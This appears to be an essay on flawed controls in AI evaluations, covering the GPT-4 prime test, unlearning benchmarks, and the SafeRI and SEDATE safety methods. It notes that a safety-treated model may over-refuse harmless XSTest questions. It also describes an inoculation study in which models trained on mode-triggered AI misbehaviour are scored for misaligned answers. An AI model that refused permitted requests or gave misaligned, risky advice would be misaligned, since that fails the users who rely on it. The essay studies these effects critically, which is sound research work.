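Here p is the model's actual accuracy at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The first part is therefore zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and the whole difference comes from accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score can therefore work well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model but be misleading for comparing two releases.

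## Faults in published evaluations and how to spot them

Comparing two releases of a model can mislead even when nobody has tried to make the newer one safer. In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. A study seemed to confirm their suspicion and spread quickly, although one of its main tests had no control.

### A test on which every right answer was "yes"

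*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one test, the model had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. In the first version of the paper, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost everything composite. On a list of primes, a model that always says "yes" scores 100% and one that always says "no" scores 0%, even though neither distinguishes primes from composites. The original test needed a control set of composite numbers, for which the right answer was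 "no".

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in both versions of the paper.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites, with a request to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes and composites, with a request for the answer alone | 59.6% | 51.0% |

With the control, the fall in accuracy shrinks from 95 points to 33, and to about 9 when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. The June version mostly no longer reasoned when asked to, and its average reply went from 638 characters to 4. Much of the remaining fall therefore came from the model ignoring an instruction. To find out whether it had lost the ability, an evaluator would have needed to get it to reason, for example by asking for the remainder of each division.

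The choice of composite numbers mattered too. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score of 84.0% means it got about 70% of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor found that it got almost none right, but they excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that the model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and more than half are even. The March version could probably recognise easy composites but not hard ones, so only the harder control made it look as if it was just guessing.

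### Harmless questions that are too easy to tell apart

Unlearning benchmarks usually have "forget" questions on the material to remove and, as a control, "retain" questions on material to keep. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found this design in 82% of them. It argues that the two sets of questions have so little in common that a method can score well just by telling them apart.

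One test replaced a wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts used for unlearning. The score of a Zephyr model treated with RMU fell 28 points to near chance. The untreated model generally did slightly better than before, so the new option hadn't made the questions themselves harder.

The model treated with RMU still had the knowledge, since it could answer the original questions. RMU seems to disrupt the model whenever a term from the hazardous texts appears, and ordinary retain questions rarely contain one. The usual retain score is therefore a fair guide to how the model will do on history homework, but not on a harmless question about a virus.

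Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to recognise questions on the topics to be forgotten, then corrupts those questions before they reach the model. The testing software put a line naming the subject above each question. Many of the harmless subjects had names like "college biology", and the classifier had learned to rely on the word "college". Without that line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

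Thaker and colleagues also put two questions about invented authors in one prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. One method made the model refuse both questions, and another, ECO, let it answer both. A model retrained without the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, so it is possible to pass the test.

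*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to four benchmarks. It measured how much of the untreated model's answer to a retain question also appeared in the unlearned model's answer. On questions about Harry Potter or celebrities, adding a forget question to the prompt typically cut this overlap to between a third and a half.

This experiment lacks a control of its own, because Hu and colleagues don't report the same figure for the untreated model. In one of their examples, the untreated model also explains Euler's theorem differently when a question about norovirus comes first, so some of the drop may come from asking two questions at once. The use of word overlap as the measure is another weakness. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that replacing it with a language-model judge changes the ranking of methods on the celebrity benchmark.

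Their version of the option swap is more convincing because it compares each model's scores with and without the swap. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the accuracy of four other methods changed by less than 2 points. The weakness that Thaker and colleagues found therefore mainly affects RMU and similar methods, not unlearning in general.

The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) accepts the broader criticism that widely separated questions make results look too good, but questions close to the boundary are harder to score. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but it's also a toxin that could be used as a weapon, so it isn't clear whether a good unlearned model should know the answer.

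### Graded controls and hand-picked failures

A better design uses harmless questions that vary in how closely they relate to the target. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made models unlearn 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages, each about one subject. They then measured the damage to the models' knowledge of those passages, of other passages about the same subject, and of passages about different subjects.

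The evaluation used multiple-choice questions to check one combination of model and method. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the unlearned passages, 3.6 on other material on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. The targeted effect is therefore about 6 points whichever control the evaluator subtracts, and nearly a third of the raw fall was general damage. The method was gradient ascent, which has no mechanism for protecting other knowledge, so gentler methods may do better.

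Su and colleagues also predicted much of the damage before any unlearning, mainly from how similar the two sets of text were. For gradient ascent on the same model, their best predictor explained about 80% of the variation in cross-validation and about 70% on a subject held out entirely. Evaluators could use such predictions to choose the near controls most likely to reveal a problem.

Searching too hard for damage can also exaggerate it. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearned models gave extremely poor answers to 75.2% of test questions near the removed material and 98.7% of questions further away, although the original models could answer them. It would be surprising if damage were greater on more distant subjects, so these figures may overstate it.

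A language model wrote the near set's questions from keywords in the forget texts, without reference to any unlearned model. For the distant set, Ko and colleagues trained a model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, then kept only those with the worst answers. The 98.7% figure mostly reflects that selection. The search shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

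### Controls that the method trained on

Scores on retain questions also understate the damage if the unlearning method has trained on those questions. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined eight earlier benchmarks for unlearning in models that handle images and found that five scored methods on the same examples used for unlearning.

One unlearning benchmark compared nine methods on test examples separate from the training examples. GADiff, which trains the model to do worse on forget examples and better on retain examples, performed best for the LLaVA model. LLaVA's average score on the new retain questions rose from 56.8% to 62.6%, as if unlearning had made it more knowledgeable. But its score on classification questions about images fell from 72.3% to 48.5%. Large gains on fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions hid that loss in the average,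 perhaps because the model had been trained on those formats during unlearning. Separate test examples don't fully solve the problem if they resemble the training examples.

Chew and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that run every method with the same settings. They compared RMU with another method, KL Min, by subtracting each one's average forget score from its average retain score. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly won and KL Min did almost nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. Testing at only one of these rates could have made either method look better, depending on the rate chosen. It's fairer to tune each method separately on one set of questions and compare them on another.

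### An average that rose because of one benchmark

*SafeRI* adds a small adapter, a set of extra weights, to a model that handles images and text. A detector monitors the model's internal state as it writes and switches the adapter on only when the next words look likely to be unsafe. With a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average safety score and the average general score both rose by 1.16 points.

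| Benchmark | Without SafeRI | With SafeRI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (multiple-choice questions about images) | 64.36 | 73.37 | +9.01 |
| MM-Vet (open-ended questions about images) | 70.76 | 66.14 | −4.62 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 48.03 | 47.13 | −0.90 |
| **Average** | **61.05** | **62.21** | **+1.16** |

Two of the three scores fell. The paper reports all three and acknowledges that the averages "conceal benchmark-level variation".

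The small Qwen model's 9-point rise on MMBench is odd because the adapter should stay off during ordinary questions about pictures, leaving the model unchanged. The three other models each lost between 1.3 and 2.1 points on MMBench. If the small Qwen model had also lost 1.6 points, its general average would have fallen by about 2.4 instead of rising. Rerunning the model without SafeRI and counting how often the adapter switched on during MMBench would show whether the gain is real.

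A single benchmark score can also hide changes in its parts. *SafeRI* combines the safe and unsafe questions in XSTest into one score. For a Llama model, that score fell by 4.06 points while the average safety score rose by 0.78. The model may have started refusing more of the safe questions, which would fit its better scores on two tests of harmful requests. Only separate results for the safe and unsafe questions could confirm this.

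### Benchmarks that only reassure

*SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes another intervention that acts only when needed. It monitors a set of neurons that are more active on aggressive text. When their activity passes a threshold, it dampens them and steers the model towards calmer text, and if that doesn't work, it substitutes a refusal. Basu and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 1% of harmless validation texts exceed it.

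The evaluation of SEDATE covered seven models and five benchmarks described as unrelated to safety: reading comprehension in several languages, logical inference, school mathematics, question answering and news summaries. In 18 of the 35 comparisons, the score was identical to two decimal places with and without SEDATE. That is good evidence that SEDATE rarely disturbs this kind of work, which is what most users need to know. But a score can't change if SEDATE never switches on, so these results provide little evidence about how well the model writes when it does.

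The news summaries are more informative because news often describes violence and crime, which makes them the only benchmark close to the sensitive subject. They were also the only benchmark on which all seven models did worse. The largest drop in the results table was 5.24 points, from 29.81 to 24.57, or about 18% of that model's score. (The paper's text mentions a drop of up to 7.6 points, which doesn't match the table.)

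Some of the other tests could not show much damage because scores were already low without treatment. One untreated model scored 20.61% on four-option reading questions, where guessing would be expected to score 25%, and 10.16% on school mathematics.

A small human study gives some idea of how good the answers are when SEDATE does act. Annotators compared its answers to harmful prompts with those of a model that had only a safety prompt, and judged SEDATE's answer less coherent in 34% of 70 pairs. This matters because an incoherent answer can be mistaken for a safe one. A fuller evaluation would include harmless requests about violent or dangerous subjects, such as summarising a murder trial, and report how often SEDATE acts on them and how good the answers are.

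*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trains models on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. It then fine-tunes the models to give risky advice while the prompt says they are in that mode, and tests them without the word. The study's eight general benchmarks address only one alternative explanation for the treated models' better behavior, that they had lost general capability.

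The paper has stronger controls than those benchmarks. One control model got the same prompts during fine-tuning but had never read the documents. It gave misaligned answers to 49% of questions like those in its training and 41% of other questions, compared with 21% and 17% for the main treated model. The prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The treated models also picked up harmless habits from the risky-advice data, such as answering in German, so they had learned from that data.

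The most revealing controls were placebos, in which three models received documents about harmless behaviour in the special mode, such as relating every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. The next table shows the average drop in the misalignment rate, in percentage points, for each kind of document.

| Documents about the special mode | Questions like the training data | Other questions |
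|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 31.5 | 20.25 |
| Harmless behaviour | 9.33 | 13.33 |

On the other questions, the harmless documents had about two-thirds of the full effect. Learning about a special mode of any kind apparently produces much of the effect, which no set of general benchmarks could have revealed. The harmless documents did not reliably protect models trained by reinforcement learning, so the result depends on the type of training.

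### A checklist, applied to SafeRI

Each question below comes from a fault in one of these papers and is answered for *SafeRI*'s claim that it makes models safer while largely preserving their general abilities. In its main test, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model became safer while its average score for general abilities barely changed.

1. **Would a model that always gave the same answer do badly?** On the prime-number test, it could score 100%. *SafeRI* includes two safety tests that penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers. On one of them, MSSBench, always helping or always refusing would score about 50%, and the main model went from 52.33 to 56.92, so it still has trouble telling safe situations from unsafe ones.

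2. **Is the claim about behaviour or ability?** GPT-4's June version stopped reasoning when asked, which many readers took for lost ability. *SafeRI* claims only safer behaviour, and its tests measure that. The original model is intact underneath, so anyone who can remove the adapter gets the old behaviour back.

3. **Did the untreated model take exactly the same test?** *BLUR* leaves out this comparison for its combined questions. *SafeRI* tests each model with and without the adapter on the same benchmarks. Repeating the untreated run would help to explain the MMBench result.

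4. **Are any harmless questions close to the sensitive subject?** Ordinary retain questions missed RMU's reaction to a virus name. *SafeRI* has the safe questions in XSTest and the safe situations in MSSBench, but its three general benchmarks are far controls. None of them focuses on legitimate work with alarming images, such as describing a weapon in a museum.

5. **Did the researchers keep the controls out of training and tuning?** Many unlearning benchmarks did not. *SafeRI* compares detector thresholds, adapter positions and activation times for the main model on benchmarks that also appear in its final results. The main model's safety average rose by 2.32 points, while the other three models gained between 0.71 and 1.16. That is what one would expect if tuning had flattered the main result, although the other models may simply respond less.

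6. **Did the rival methods get a fair chance?** The winner between RMU and KL Min depended on the learning rate. *SafeRI* explores its own settings but reports only one result per model for DPO, the rival fine-tuning method that cost the main model so much general ability. A milder version of DPO might have cost less. The paper rightly declines to treat a 72-billion-parameter model as a controlled comparison, since a model's general capability can raise its safety scores, as Ren and colleagues found for many benchmarks.

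7. **Did anyone choose the questions because a model failed them?** This explains the 98.7% failure rate in the study of knowledge holes. *SafeRI* uses existing benchmarks, so it doesn't have this problem.

8. **Can readers see every result separately?** *SafeRI* does well here, apart from combining the safe and unsafe halves of two tests.

9. **Could each score have moved?** Several of SEDATE's could not. *SafeRI*'s general scores had plenty of room to fall, but the main model already scored 99.62% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, so that test could hardly show an improvement. The paper should also report how often the adapter switches on during the general benchmarks.

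10. **Is there a placebo?** Documents about baking accounted for part of the effect of inoculation. *SafeRI*'s main experiments include an ablation that leaves the adapter on all the time, but no placebo. Switching the adapter on at random moments, for the same total time, would show whether the detector's timing matters or just using the adapter less.

11. **Is the change larger than the noise?** A test can easily be too small, like the ten-prompt refusal test that Xu and colleagues had to replace. *SafeRI*'s main tables have no error bars. When the adapter stayed on for 4, 8 or 12 steps at a time, the general average was 65.00, 67.64 and 67.07. The shortest setting did the most damage, which is hard to explain and may be partly noise. The reported loss of 0.21 points is much smaller than these differences, so it doesn't establish that the true loss is negligible.

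*SafeRI*'s best-supported result is that using the adapter selectively harms general capability less than leaving it on. In all four models, the average score on three general benchmarks was 4 to 17 points higher with selective use. The evidence that selective use barely reduces general capability is weaker, because it depends on small changes in that average and, for the smallest model, on an unexplained 9-point gain.
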